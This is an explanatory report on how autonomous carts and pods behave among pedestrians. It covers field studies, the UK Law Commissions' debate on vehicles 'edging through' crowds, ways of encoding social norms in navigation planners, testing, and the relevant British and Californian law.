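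The experiment is better evidence of what people do once they are certain a vehicle will give way than of whether they will ever become certain, because Şahin and colleagues gave participants that certainty. Nobody could be hurt, and the game rewarded speed. The equal-risk comparison also depends partly on what participants chose to do in the human-driven trials, so the close match between 71% and 72% is less reliable than it looks. The person who walked out first had already stopped the traffic, so anyone who followed was taking advantage of a safe road.

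### Driverless pods in Greenwich

People who met real pods in London mostly got out of the way. *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing* (Hulse, 2022) studied a 2018 trial on the Greenwich Peninsula, in which four electric pods ran at about 9 miles per hour through a space that had been for pedestrians and cyclists. The pods were 1.7 metres wide and had "driverless" written on the side. Each carried a steward, but reflections on the windows hid the people inside.

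Before the trial, Hulse surveyed 267 adults who lived or worked in the borough. They rated a pedestrian's risk about the same among autonomous vehicles as among ordinary ones, so they did not yet hold the belief that Millard-Ball's prediction requires.

During the trial, researchers watched 66 people cross a pod's path at a junction without a marked crossing. Only 11% waited for the pod to pass, while 48% crossed in front of it and 41% stepped out as it approached and then went round behind it. In total, 89% didn't wait, compared with 60 to 65% of pedestrians at such places in earlier studies of ordinary traffic. About half of those who crossed in front did so when the pod was ten metres away or less, a distance it covered in 2.4 seconds.

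These figures seem to show pedestrians taking advantage of the pod, but its low speed also makes it reasonable to cross. The ordinary vehicles in the earlier studies were mostly cars on other roads, and Hulse had no human-driven pod to compare with. Nearly a fifth of those who crossed in front of the pod sped up as they did so, which suggests they weren't counting on it to stop.

In a straight section further along, the researchers recorded 264 encounters in which a pod and a pedestrian, jogger or cyclist passed each other. When the pod came head-on, 95% of people moved over, compared with 73% when it came from behind. Hulse thinks this was mainly because people couldn't see a quiet electric vehicle behind them. People in groups moved over less often than people on their own, whereas groups on the Sydney campus had yielded more often than expected from their numbers.

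Only one person, a young man, deliberately blocked a pod. He noticed it behind him, stayed in front and made it follow him slowly. Eventually he swore at it, made a gesture and let it through. Another man pressed his face against a pod's window and forced it to stop, apparently out of delight.

Greenwich also offers some evidence on which side people choose in a country that drives on the left. Of those who met a pod head-on, 65% moved to their right and 30% to their left. The route had a hoarding on one side and open ground on the other, and 82% moved towards the open ground, so the amount of room mattered more than the traffic rule or any habit walkers have of moving right.

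Hulse concludes that the prediction did not come true, but warns that the pods were new and that people who meet them every day may learn that they can safely hold them up. People also rarely tested the shuttles deliberately in La Rochelle and Trikala. Participants in Şahin and colleagues' experiment in Oldenburg, however, already knew at the start what a commuter might take a year to learn. The two studies are therefore compatible, since people don't exploit a vehicle while they are unsure of it, but many would if they were sure of it and in a hurry.

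### The question the Law Commissions asked

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that advise on reforming British law, asked in their consultation paper *Automated Vehicles* (2018) whether it could ever be acceptable to program a vehicle to "edge through" pedestrians, so that anyone who does not move "faces some chance of being injured". Here, edging through means only creeping forward into a group so that people make way, while the Commissions' version adds a risk of injury.

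The paper starts from how human drivers behave. On a busy shopping street, a driver with right of way may roll forward, and people move because the vehicle might otherwise touch them. The paper quotes Fox and colleagues' argument that a vehicle without a credible threat would make no progress. It also mentions a trial in which pedestrians knowingly obstructed autonomous minibuses once every three hours, which is a nuisance but far from gridlock, and the fear that a group could surround a vehicle and hold its passengers prisoner.

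The Commissions saw a difficulty in that a human driver can tell when it would be wrong to creep forward, such as when a crowd has gathered round a casualty lying in the road. A vehicle's sensors may detect little difference between this crowd and one gathered round a street musician.

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2019) analyses the replies of the 125 respondents who addressed the question. About 60 strongly opposed the idea. About 30 argued for it, most of them only in certain circumstances or with safeguards. The respondents chose to reply, and many were developers, lawyers or campaigners, so the numbers don't measure public opinion.

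The wording also makes the opposition hard to interpret. Someone who objects to injuring pedestrians has to answer no, even if they would accept a cart that crept forward and always stopped before contact. The charity Deafblind UK took almost exactly this position, saying it would accept edging only if sensors stopped the vehicle before it touched anyone.

### Who would be hit

Fox supported edging through most strongly, and again compared the vehicle's threat to nuclear deterrence, in which the threat would be carried out extremely rarely. The developer Wayve Technologies expected vehicles would need to edge through in most city centres because of how people already behave there. The developer FiveAI and the law firm Mills & Reeve thought it reasonable for people who stay in front of a vehicle to expect some risk of injury, as they would with a human driver, and stressed that speeds would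 be low.

Deterrence only works on people who know about the threat, and the people it can't deter would be harmed most. In the one-turn game, a pedestrian who sees the vehicle and plays well is hit in one encounter in four million. A person who walks on without noticing it is hit in one encounter in 2,000, which is 2,000 times as often. Those likely to walk on include blind people, toddlers and anyone looking at a phone. A deaf person may not hear the vehicle behind them, and someone with a walking frame may see it but be too slow to get out of the way.

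Several respondents made this objection. One person polled by Disability Equality Scotland asked what would happen to wheelchair users trying to push themselves along while a car tried to get through.

If the vehicle braked for anyone who seemed unaware and reserved the threat for people who had looked at it, pedestrians would have a reason to look away. Those who wanted to go first could stare at their phones and walk. The vehicle would again be giving way to them, and the pedestrians around it would be less aware of it.

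In a terminal, some disabled people also need the vehicle to get through, because carts and autonomous wheelchairs carry passengers who struggle to walk. Hulse points out that a vehicle that always yields would lengthen journeys and be less useful to those who need it. A rule that leaves a disabled passenger stuck behind a crowd of healthy travellers is hardly neutral. This is a good reason to look for a way through the crowd, but it doesn't justify risking injury to another disabled person.

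Some opponents objected more to putting vehicles before people than to the danger. John Parkin, a professor, replied that cities are for people and that vehicles should be subservient to their needs. The walking and cycling charity Sustrans thought the idea reflected decades of transport policy dominated by cars. Their objection is stronger in a concourse than on a road, because FiveAI and Mills & Reeve were thinking of people who get in the way of traffic, and a traveller standing under a departure board isn't in the way until the cart arrives.

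### Creeping forward without contact

Apollo Vehicle Safety, another respondent, distinguished between edging forward to encourage people to give way and deliberately letting the vehicle touch someone, which it thought was unlikely ever to be acceptable. FiveAI wrote that a vehicle might edge through a crowd perfectly safely, because the chance of injury doesn't rise in proportion as the vehicle gets closer to a person.

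Braking distances support this. Suppose a cart takes 0.3 seconds to react and then slows gently, by two metres per second every second. It needs nearly six metres to stop from its top speed of 9.5 miles per hour, but only about 21 centimetres from half a metre per second. At that lower speed, a 500-kilogram cart has roughly 60 joules of kinetic energy, slightly less than a person walking. It could still crush a foot under a wheel or trap somebody against a wall, but it can approach a person slowly and stop half a metre away, leaving a margin for misjudgement.

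Some risk remains whenever the cart moves, because sensors and brakes can fail. But a designer's trying to bring this risk as close to zero as possible is importantly different from keeping it above zero so that people will be afraid.

The Freight Transport Association would allow a vehicle to edge forward among moving pedestrians, who can walk past it, but not towards people who are standing still. A cart has more ways to get through a moving crowd, since it can join a stream of people going its way or enter a space as it opens. Standing people may have gathered around something the cart can't detect, or they may have their backs to the cart, as one group in Sydney did.

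Yet standing groups are the most common obstruction in a corridor, and an outright ban would leave the cart waiting for the conversation to end. It would make more sense for the cart to be more cautious around standing groups, for example by stopping further away, making a quiet sound and approaching only after someone has turned round or begun to move. If nobody does, it could ask a member of staff to look through its camera.

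### Warnings, detours, human drivers and new laws

Respondents also proposed alternatives to edging through. Amey, an infrastructure company, suggested an alarm or spoken message like that of a reversing lorry. Apollo Vehicle Safety mentioned increasingly strident alerts or even a spray of water, "for the sake of provoking debate". A sound helps when people haven't noticed the vehicle, which caused the longest delay in Sydney. But deaf people wouldn't hear it, and people in a terminal full of beeping carts would soon learn to ignore the noise. A quiet motor sound seems preferable to a spoken request, since the Waterloo participants disliked a cart that asked people to move.

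Others wanted the vehicle to avoid crowds. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers thought that location data and traffic alerts could send it another way. Under the waiting formula, halving a flow of two people per second cuts the average wait from 25 minutes to 50 seconds, so rerouting would probably be very effective. An airport knows when its flights land, so it could hold a cart for a few minutes or send it along an emptier corridor. But if the only route to the gate runs through the crowd, the cart still has to get through.

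Many respondents, including the Automobile Association and Cycling UK, said that a vehicle should hand control back to a human when it needs to edge through. This gives the decision to somebody who can recognise a casualty or a school party. It helps little if the vehicle is an empty wheelchair, or if the passenger booked a cart because they couldn't manage the trip alone. A remote operator could take over, but would see the crowd through a camera and might be looking after several vehicles. Handing over control also doesn't settle whether it is acceptable to frighten people into moving, since the effect on them is the same whether a human or software is driving.

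A few wanted to make it an offence to obstruct an automated vehicle, with the vehicle's own recordings as evidence. The virtual-street study with a police officer suggests that enforcement might work against people who block vehicles deliberately. Sustrans replied that existing offences cover obstructing traffic and that people must remain free to cross where they wish. A group of rights-of-way managers added that most country roads have no pavement, so people have to walk on the carriageway. The Commissions had written in 2018 that it did not seem justified to restrict pedestrians' movement because of automated vehicles' shortcomings.

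In a terminal, such an offence would mostly apply to the wrong people. Nearly everyone who held up the vehicles in Sydney and Greenwich either hadn't noticed them or was walking in a group. The young man who made a pod follow him had broken a social norm at most, and he stopped of his own accord.

### Does the cart need to be dangerous?

On the present evidence, a slow cart can make progress without posing a risk of injury. It does need people to make way, so it has to show that it is trying to get through. It can do this by creeping forward rather than standing still, and it can stop short of contact every time. In the terms of the game, a pedestrian who blocks the cart still faces a penalty, because they have to stay half a metre from a machine while its passenger and everyone behind it look at them.

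That penalty is small, and it falls more on people who stay where they are than on people who are crossing. A traveller who knows that the cart always stops can walk in front of it without slowing down and lose nothing. If everybody in a dense stream did that, the cart would stall as Fox expects, and the airport would have to reroute it, send staff or paint a lane. Fox's argument therefore holds for a crowd of people who know the cart will stop and care only about their own time. The field studies have not found such a crowd, but none lasted long enough for one to form.

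An airport could watch for this by recording each month the share of people who make way for its carts. At two people per second, a fall from three-quarters to half would raise the average wait at each crossing from nine seconds to 50. Passengers would start missing flights well before anyone had to consider running into people.

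## How is a rule or a convention written into the software?

A cart creeps towards a group and stops half a metre short because of its planner, the part of the software that chooses its movements. Several times a second, the planner predicts where the people nearby will go, compares the movements open to the cart and picks one. A designer can build a norm into this process in four ways:

- A hard constraint removes every movement that breaks the norm, so the planner can't choose it.
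- A weighted penalty makes such a movement more costly, so the planner chooses it only if the alternatives are worse.
- A learned pattern comes from recordings of people, and the norm is whatever regularity the software picks up from them.
- A worded norm is a sentence such as "don't go between people who are talking", which a language or vision model has to apply to what the cameras show.

None of these methods distinguishes traffic rules from social conventions. "Overtake on the left" takes the same form in software whether the designer found it in the traffic code or saw people do it on an escalator. In most of this section, "human-like" means like a pedestrian, but for the Waterloo planner it means like a human driver.

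### One decision in cost points

Suppose a self-driving cart comes up behind a group in a corridor where people overtake on the left. The planner gives each option penalty points for delay, closeness to people and broken conventions, then picks the option with the lowest total.

| Option | Group walking, left side clear | Group stopped, children on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Overtake on the left | 13 | 35 |
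| Follow the group | 20 | 60 |
| Overtake on the right | 23 | 23 |
| Go through the middle | 42 | 42 |

The penalty for overtaking on the right includes 10 points for breaking the convention. When the left side is clear, the cart overtakes on the left, with a total penalty of 13 points. Then children come along the left side and the group stops, so going left and waiting both carry large penalties. The cart now overtakes on the right, with a total penalty of 23 points, breaking the convention to stay away from the children.

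If the designer had written the convention as a hard constraint, the cart could not use the right side at all. The remaining option with the lowest penalty would be the left, at 35, so the cart would drive past the children to keep to the customary side.

Any penalty between 0 and 22 would produce the same choices as 10. In the first scene, both sides cost 13 without the penalty, so any penalty sends the cart left. In the second scene, the cart goes right as long as the penalty is below 22. Above 22, the penalty has the same effect as the hard constraint. A designer can therefore set the penalty imprecisely, but has to know roughly how large the other costs will be.

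Hard constraints suit norms that nothing should override, such as never planning a path through a person. An inspector can check a hard constraint by searching the cart's log for forbidden movements, any one of which is a fault. The inspector should also test scenes in which every option breaks some constraint, to check that the designer has provided a fallback.

When a convention is written as a penalty, one pass on the right proves nothing. The inspector needs to know how many points the other options had at that moment, so the planner should record the itemised points for each decision. In the example, the log would include the 22 points that the children added to the left side. People could then argue about whether 22 is enough, which is more useful than arguing about whether the cart "follows the convention".

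### Conventions as costs

Roboticists have long written social conventions as constraints on a robot's route. *COMPANION* (Kirby, Simmons and Forlizzi, 2009) did this for personal space and keeping to one side of a hallway. Its planner applied these constraints to the whole route, whereas many other robots reacted to people only at close range.

The word "constraint" is misleading here. *Social Robot Navigation* (Kirby, 2010), the thesis that developed the method, represents each convention as a mathematical cost, or a penalty in the terms used above, and the designer can change the robot's behaviour by changing the weights. A regulator who reads that a cart has a "constraint" on its passing side should ask whether the planner can break it by accepting a penalty.

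Kirby also had a robot called Grace pass people in a hallway. The people interpreted its movements according to human social norms, and attributed different personalities to it depending on how much social behaviour the software included. Adjusting the weights may therefore also change whether the cart seems polite.

### The MIT robot

A designer can also apply the penalty during training. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions in a simulation and gradually learns to choose those that earn a high score, which is calculated by a formula called the reward function. In *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017) used this method at MIT to train a small robot to keep right when it met people and to overtake them on the left.

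One paper argued that it is hard to specify exactly how a person gets past another, but easy to specify what not to do. Its reward function therefore penalised the robot whenever another walker was in certain areas around it. For head-on meetings, the area was one to four metres ahead of the robot and up to two metres to its right, where somebody walking towards the robot would pass it on the wrong side. Similar areas covered overtaking and crossing.

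The areas didn't have to be exact. Making them 30% smaller increased training from 700 rounds to 1,250 but hardly changed the robot's behaviour. Areas that were too large could make training fail.

Without the penalty, the simulated robots developed their own convention. They mostly kept right when they met but also tended to overtake on the right, a combination people wouldn't expect in either left-hand or right-hand countries. The table shows how often the robots followed the right-hand convention in 200 random test cases.

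| Encounter | No penalty, two robots | With penalty, two robots | With penalty, four robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting head-on | 90% | 98% | 88% |
| Crossing | 68% | 85% | 71% |
| Overtaking | 37% | 83% | 70% |

The penalty had the biggest effect on overtaking. It worked less well with four robots than with two, probably because a robot that makes room for several others has fewer chances to pick its side. The paper's summary figure of about 85% adherence applies to the easier two-robot tests. Chen and colleagues report that following the convention increased the extra time per trip by about 20%, from a baseline of only about a quarter of a second.

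They then ran the robot at walking pace, 1.2 metres per second, through a busy MIT building. It travelled to ten random destinations, on average more than 50 metres apart, while about ten people a minute came within two metres of it. A safety driver walked behind and never had to intervene. Chu (2017), in *New robot rolls with the rules of pedestrian conduct*, reports that the robot also got past a tour group. The researchers reported only that it "generally respected social norms" and did not count violations, so the percentages come entirely from simulation.

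Their simulation test would also work on the log of a real cart. It counts a violation if another walker stays in one of the penalised areas for more than half a second. They ran every test case twice, the second time mirrored, so that the layout couldn't favour one side. An airport could do the same in simulation. If a cart goes left in one corridor and right in its mirror image, the layout is determining the side instead of the convention.

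An inspector can't skip these tests and just read the reward function, because a penalty doesn't guarantee that the software learns the rule. In Chen and colleagues' work, robots lost points every time they passed on the wrong side, but could still do it after 2,000 rounds of training. The team also had to mirror some of the practice runs to help the software discover the other side.

### When the planner finds no safe path

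A planner can satisfy every norm by keeping the vehicle still. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes the freezing robot problem, which arises when a scene becomes so complex that the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes unnecessary detours.

A reasonable rule, such as "stay out of any place where a person may be", can leave the cart almost nowhere to go. Suppose the planner can predict each person's position three seconds ahead to within 1.5 metres, and the cart's centre has to stay another 0.6 metres away. Each person then blocks a circle of about 14 square metres. If people are scattered at random with one person per eight square metres, about 18% of the floor remains open. At one person per two square metres, only about 0.1% remains open, and the cart would still need a connected path through that space.

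Better predictions shrink the circles, but they may not be enough. A dense crowd may have no gap even if the planner predicts exactly where everybody would walk if the robot weren't there. People get through such crowds because others shift a little to let them pass, and a planner that treats each person's path as fixed doesn't account for this.

*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, by Trautman, Ma and colleagues, describes a planner that considers the paths of the robot and the people together. It treats a combination of paths as unlikely if any two come too close, finds the most likely combination, and moves the robot along its own path in it. The plan may therefore include someone stepping slightly aside, as people usually do.

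Researchers tested a cooperative planner in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, collecting 488 runs over about three months. The robot had to travel six metres between the buffet, the pizza counter and the drinks. At nearly one person per square metre, the cooperative planner did about as well as a person steering by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often, and a simpler planner that only reacted to obstacles failed above 0.55 people per square metre. A test operator stayed within a few metres of the robot on every run, which the researchers acknowledge probably affected the crowd.

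The diners also had to notice the robot. They could hardly see the original version once the room filled up, so the researchers built it up to the size of a human torso and gave it a sun hat. In the Sydney footage, too, people made way once they knew the vehicle was there. A planner that assumes people will step aside is dangerous around someone who hasn't seen the cart or can't move quickly. The planner should therefore assume cooperation when it searches for a path, but the cart should still be able to stop if the person doesn't move.

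### Inside the Waterloo planner

After their survey, the Waterloo researchers built a planner for vehicles of this kind (Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues, 2024, *Uncertainty-Aware DRL for Autonomous Vehicle Crowd Navigation in Shared Space*). They trained it by reinforcement learning on recordings from a shared space at Bergedorf station in Hamburg.

The planner receives the vehicle's position, speed, heading, size and destination every half second, and the position of each pedestrian within 15 metres. A separate program predicts where the pedestrians will be over the next three seconds and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The planner then chooses a speed and a change of direction.

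An earlier version of the prediction program was far too confident. The area that should have contained a pedestrian's actual position 99% of the time contained it only about 57% of the time. After the researchers changed the program's training, the figure rose to about 98%. This matters most for people standing still, who may start walking without warning.

The reward function has these terms:

- Reaching the destination earns 10 points.
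- A collision loses 20 points.
- Coming within one metre of a pedestrian loses more points the closer the vehicle gets. At half a metre it loses 10.
- If there is no such intrusion, each metre of progress earns one point, while sharp turns and reversing lose points.
- A chance of more than 10% of hitting someone's predicted position also loses points. The penalty is 10 for a prediction half a second ahead, and halves with each further half second.

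The researchers took 310 scenes from the recordings, each following one real vehicle, and kept a fifth of them for testing. Compared with a model that used the predictions but ignored their uncertainty, the new planner had 40% fewer collisions and kept 15% more distance from pedestrians, though both improvements are less impressive than they sound.

The collision rate fell from 5% to 3% of the 62 test runs (a fifth of 310), or from about three collisions to two. One of the paper's tables gives 2% instead of 3%, which would be one collision. The distance was measured only when the vehicle was already inside someone's personal space, where its closest approach averaged 0.74 metres, up from 0.64. The new planner spent more of its time in people's personal space, 3.1% compared with 1.8%. The drivers in the original recordings completed all the test scenes without a collision.

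The researchers also tested a version of the personal-space penalty that rises with the vehicle's speed and doubles at its top speed. This may be more useful to an airport than the paper's main result. In planners that made no predictions, it cut collisions from 7% of runs to 2%. But the researchers trained their best planner without it, so the paper doesn't show whether the two improvements add up.

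They also changed the reward for reaching the destination and left everything else alone:

| Points for arriving | Arrived | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 0% | 7% |
| 10 | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| 100 | 90% | 7% | 3% |

With so few test runs, the exact percentages don't mean much, but the direction is what one would expect. Raising the reward for arriving weakens every norm about pedestrians, even if the designer changes none of them directly. An operator who promises faster journeys and retrains the software accordingly could weaken these norms without noticing.

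### Which of the surveyed norms got in?

Only two of the five norms that Golchoubian and colleagues drew from their survey have even a rough counterpart in this reward function. The penalties for personal space and predicted collisions keep the vehicle away from people where possible. The penalty for sharp turns favours changing speed over swerving, and the trained planner mostly slowed down and stayed on course.

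The reward function has no term for the passing side, which was the survey's best-known result. It has none for signals either, since the planner can only choose speed and direction. Every pedestrian is a circle with a radius of 0.3 metres, so the planner can't treat a child differently from an adult. The reward function also has no term for groups, so there is no extra penalty for going between two friends if there is enough room.

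The simulation would have been poorly suited to teaching the vehicle which side to pass on. A convention helps because people expect it and adjust to it, but the simulated pedestrians replay the paths that real people took in Hamburg, whatever the vehicle does. Golchoubian and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the vehicle can't learn to rely on people getting out of its way. The planner might be slow in a concourse, though, where it has to rely on that to some extent. Even the busiest Hamburg scenes had only about one person per 20 square metres.

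The researchers also compared their planner with several that used hard constraints. These planners calculated a short series of movements, carried out the first and then calculated again. One, which had to stay at least a metre from everybody, reached its destination in 84% of runs, collided in 7% and ran out of time in the rest. A distance rule can lead to collisions because sometimes no movement through a crowd satisfies it, and the program then produces an erratic path. When the researchers let this planner come closer to people in order to find a solution, it intruded on them more and collided just as often. The best of the hard-constraint planners limited the chance of a collision instead of setting a minimum distance, and collided in 5% of runs.

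A regulator can check the reward function for what the designer left out. If it has no term for the passing side, any tendency of the cart to pass on one side is an accident of training. Even if the term is there, the regulator still has to test the finished planner, which outputs a speed and a direction without showing how each term contributed.

### Learning a convention from recordings

A designer can try to infer the penalties from people's behaviour instead of choosing them. One method, inverse reinforcement learning, finds penalties that would explain a set of recorded paths. A common version assumes that the probability of a path is proportional to e^(−total penalty). If people overtake on the left four times as often as on the right, and nothing else favours either side, the penalty for overtaking on the right must be ln 4, or about 1.4 points, higher than for overtaking on the left.

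The planner should then always take the path it scores best. If it instead chose each path as often as the recorded people did, it would also copy their lapses, such as those they make when meeting someone head-on.

The condition "nothing else favours either side" is harder to write into software. In Greenwich, most people who met a pod head-on moved towards the open ground. Software trained on those recordings might learn to keep to one side when the real habit was to move where there was room. Chen and colleagues also objected that people's paths vary so much, even for the same person in the same situation, that the patterns may not carry over to other places.

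An inspector can't check a learned norm by reading the software, because no line of code states it. The best check is to compare the cart's behaviour with recordings from the building where it will run, using recordings it wasn't trained on, and then to repeat the comparison with the scenes mirrored. The operator should also keep the training recordings so that any odd behaviour can be traced to its source later.

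### Norm-guided planners of 2025 and 2026

Newer planners combine these methods. *RLSLM* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2025) puts a discomfort formula from psychology experiments into a reward function. In this formula, discomfort falls with the square of the distance and is greater in front of a person than behind. The planner then looks for a short path that causes little discomfort.

Thirty people in virtual-reality headsets stood in a scene while a simulated walker went around them, and rated their comfort from 1 to 5. The new planner averaged 4.21, which was 1.12 points more than the better of two older rule-based planners, one of which was *COMPANION*. Asking the people affected gives better evidence about comfort than counting collisions. However, the people in the scenes all stood still, so the study provides no evidence about overtaking or head-on meetings.

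The formula may also be wrong for carts. In its published values, a person's own contribution to the discomfort is roughly 40 to 50% greater in front than behind, so a reward function that copied the formula would steer the cart behind people. But the people in the Waterloo survey were more worried about a cart coming from behind.

*SoGuDiff* (Schaible, Ji and colleagues, 2026), also from the University of Waterloo, lets the operator adjust the norms after training. Its planner has four settings, each from −1 to 1, that control how much distance the robot keeps, which side it passes on, how readily it yields and how strongly it avoids splitting groups. An airport in Singapore could switch the passing side without retraining the planner. The settings for passing side and groups cover norms missing from the 2024 planner.

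The planner that Schaible and colleagues trained uses a diffusion model, which starts from random paths and refines them step by step into plausible ones. Each example path in the training data varied only one setting, and the planner combines the settings when it runs. The examples came from another program that scored paths using social penalties written by people, so the learned pattern ultimately comes from those penalties.

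A separate program then adjusts the chosen path to what the robot can physically do and checks that the path stays clear of people and obstacles. If the path fails the check, the robot makes a controlled stop. This division helps with inspection because an engineer can test the collision check by itself and the operator can publish the four settings. But the check assumes that people keep walking at their current speed and in the same direction, which a toddler may not do. And a setting of 1 for "passing side" doesn't guarantee which side the robot takes, so the inspector still has to count how often it passes on each side.

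### Telling a model the norm, or not telling it

The remaining method is to put the norm into words. A language model that can interpret images might recognise a queue or a conversation without anyone defining it in metres, and it already contains a great deal of information about manners. Two 2026 tests examine whether such models follow unstated norms.

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on 550 simulated scenes. In each, the model had an ordinary goal, such as reaching a bin across the road, that it could achieve with or without breaking a social norm. The researchers scored the model's actions and ignored its explanations. The instructions either mentioned no norm, gave a general reminder such as "follow traffic rules", or stated the specific rule.

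| Result, average of three models | No norm mentioned | General reminder | Specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the norm, all tasks | 24.7% | 43.9% | 63.8% |
| Kept the norm and reached the goal | 20.3% | 34.5% | 50.6% |
| Kept the norm when giving way | 38.0% | 90.0% | 97.0% |
| Kept the norm when queueing | 9.3% | 35.3% | 32.0% |
| Kept the norm when crossing a road | 37.3% | 42.7% | 38.7% |

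When no norm was mentioned, the models reached their goal 67.4% of the time but followed the norm in only about a quarter of the scenes. Stating the rule made them much more likely to give way but hardly more likely to use a pedestrian crossing, even though the crossing is the clearest case of a traffic rule. Perhaps the models could identify the right action but couldn't plan a route over the crossing from the image.

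Noticing the relevant detail seems to be a bigger problem than knowing the norm. Gemini 3 Pro followed the norm in 21.6% of scenes without help, in 24.5% when given general norms from a large database, and in 67.1% when given a description of the relevant part of the scene that named no norm. This suggests that telling a cart "there are two people talking on the left" may be more useful than giving it a long list of norms.

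The specific rule also has to suit a machine. In the "giving way" task, the rule required the model to speak politely to anyone who blocked its path, but people in the Waterloo survey disliked this behavior in a cart. A cart could therefore score well on this task and still annoy people in a terminal.

The models may have seen such everyday norms in training. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ruled this out by inventing 50 arbitrary norms, such as standing in a zigzag queue or using only a certain door. A newcomer entered a simulated café, shop or similar place and had 200 steps to work out the norm. A red cross appeared on anyone who broke it. *NormGym* then tested whether the newcomer could complete its task without breaking the norm.

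Claude Opus 5 managed this 55.3% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its score rose to 90.7%. Humans scored 88%, but this counts only the best performance for each of 25 norms, so typical people may do worse. Claude Opus 5 scored 48.5% on the norms about how and when to move, which included the direction of circulation.

The models learned mainly from their own violations. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that nobody could come within six squares of an agent from another group. It saw others do so 173 times without a red cross, and gave up the belief only after its own next mistake. Most of the human participants said they had learned at least partly by watching others. Learning from its own violations is a problem for a cart, because its mistakes may frighten or hurt someone. Real people also don't display red crosses,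 and many will move away without saying anything.

Newer models may well do better on both tests, but based on these results, an operator should state the norms rather than expect the cart to infer them. The tested models also chose moves such as going to the table or moving one square to the left, so a cart would still need an ordinary planner to control its speed and steering.

To check a norm written as a sentence, an engineer can copy the design of Zhao and colleagues and run the same scene with and without the sentence. If the cart behaves the same way both times, the sentence has no effect. The engineer should also repeat each scene several times and try different wordings, because a language model's answers can vary. Even if the model explains its behavior, the engineer still needs the log of what the cart did, since a model can describe a norm correctly while breaking it.

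### How many test runs are enough?

*A short methodological review on social robot navigation benchmarking* (Chhetri, Torrejón and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have not agreed on how to benchmark robots that move among people. A regulator comparing two suppliers' carts would therefore first have to specify the test scenes and define a violation. Otherwise, one supplier might count a violation after half a second and the other after two seconds.

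The number of runs also matters. A cart that gets through 62 test scenes without a collision could still have a true collision rate of nearly 5%, because a cart with that rate would have about a one-in-twenty chance of avoiding a collision in all 62. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000 runs without a collision, which is feasible in simulation but slow in a real terminal.

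A perfect record of following a convention would be suspicious, because a cart that overtook on the left in all 3,000 runs would also have driven past the children. The tester needs some scenes in which the cart should keep to the customary side and others in which it should leave it, and somebody has to classify the scenes beforehand.

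## What does the law require of a vehicle among pedestrians?

On a public road, a vehicle that runs a red light or fails to stop for someone on a zebra crossing breaks the law, whatever the local custom. Indoors, the operator's own rules and general duties of care replace most traffic rules. In laws on self-driving vehicles, "human-like" means like a careful human driver. Rules for pavement robots mostly treat the robot as a pedestrian with lower priority than people.

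### Where traffic law stops

In Britain, the offences of careless and dangerous driving in the Road Traffic Act 1988 apply on "a road or other public place". A concourse is unlikely to count as a road, so the offences would apply there only if it is a public place, which depends largely on who can get in. Anybody can walk into a shopping mall or a check-in hall, but only passengers and staff can go past airport security, so it is debatable whether the area beyond is still "public".

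The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the conditions for using self-driving vehicles on roads and in other public places in Britain, so a self-driving cart in a check-in hall might fall under the same Act as a robotaxi. It is unclear whether the Act covers a machine built only for indoor floors, and an operator would be wise to ask the regulator before carrying passengers.

Other laws apply to the cart wherever it runs. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect staff and the public from the risks of their work, so far as is reasonably practicable. In England and Wales, the Occupiers' Liability Act 1957 requires whoever controls a building to take reasonable care that visitors are safe. The workplace regulations of 1992 come closest to a traffic rule, requiring that people and vehicles can circulate safely and are sufficiently separated where they share a route. The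 Waterloo survey produced a similar norm of keeping the cart's path separate. None of these laws specifies which side to overtake on.

California law has much the same effect, but for a different reason. The rules of the road in its Vehicle Code apply only on highways, unless a section names some other place. For example, the section on reckless driving also covers off-street car parks. A highway is a publicly maintained way that is open to the public for vehicular travel, so a concourse is not a highway.

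Traffic signs apply in more places than driving rules do. NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, regulates vehicle safety in the United States. In a request for information sent to the robotaxi company Waymo, it defined traffic control devices broadly, to include signs, signals and markings on pedestrian facilities and on site roadways open to public travel. The road around a mall can therefore have the same kinds of signs as a city street, but this doesn't extend the overtaking rules to pedestrian areas inside the mall.

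If an airport's carts overtake on the left, it is usually because the airport chose that rule, but the rule still matters legally. After a collision, an injured traveller would try to show that the airport had been careless, and it would help her case if the cart had broken the airport's own published rule. Following the rule wouldn't necessarily protect the airport, because a court is unlikely to excuse a cart for hitting a child just because it was overtaking on the left.

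### The careful and competent driver

Under section 1 of the Automated Vehicles Act, a vehicle passes the self-driving test if its maker designed or adapted it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, so a rare breach doesn't automatically disqualify a vehicle.

The Secretary of State for Transport must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles when deciding what counts as safe. The Department for Transport published a draft for consultation on 17 June 2026, and the consultation closed on 9 September. The wording discussed here comes from that draft and may change in the final statement.

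The Act sets two aims for the statement. Authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads must be safer with them than without them. The government must also report every year on how the whole self-driving fleet performs.

"Careful and competent" sets a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. During their four-year review, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission offered three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or a driver who is safer than average. Respondents agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but otherwise disagreed. When an earlier government proposed the careful and competent standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

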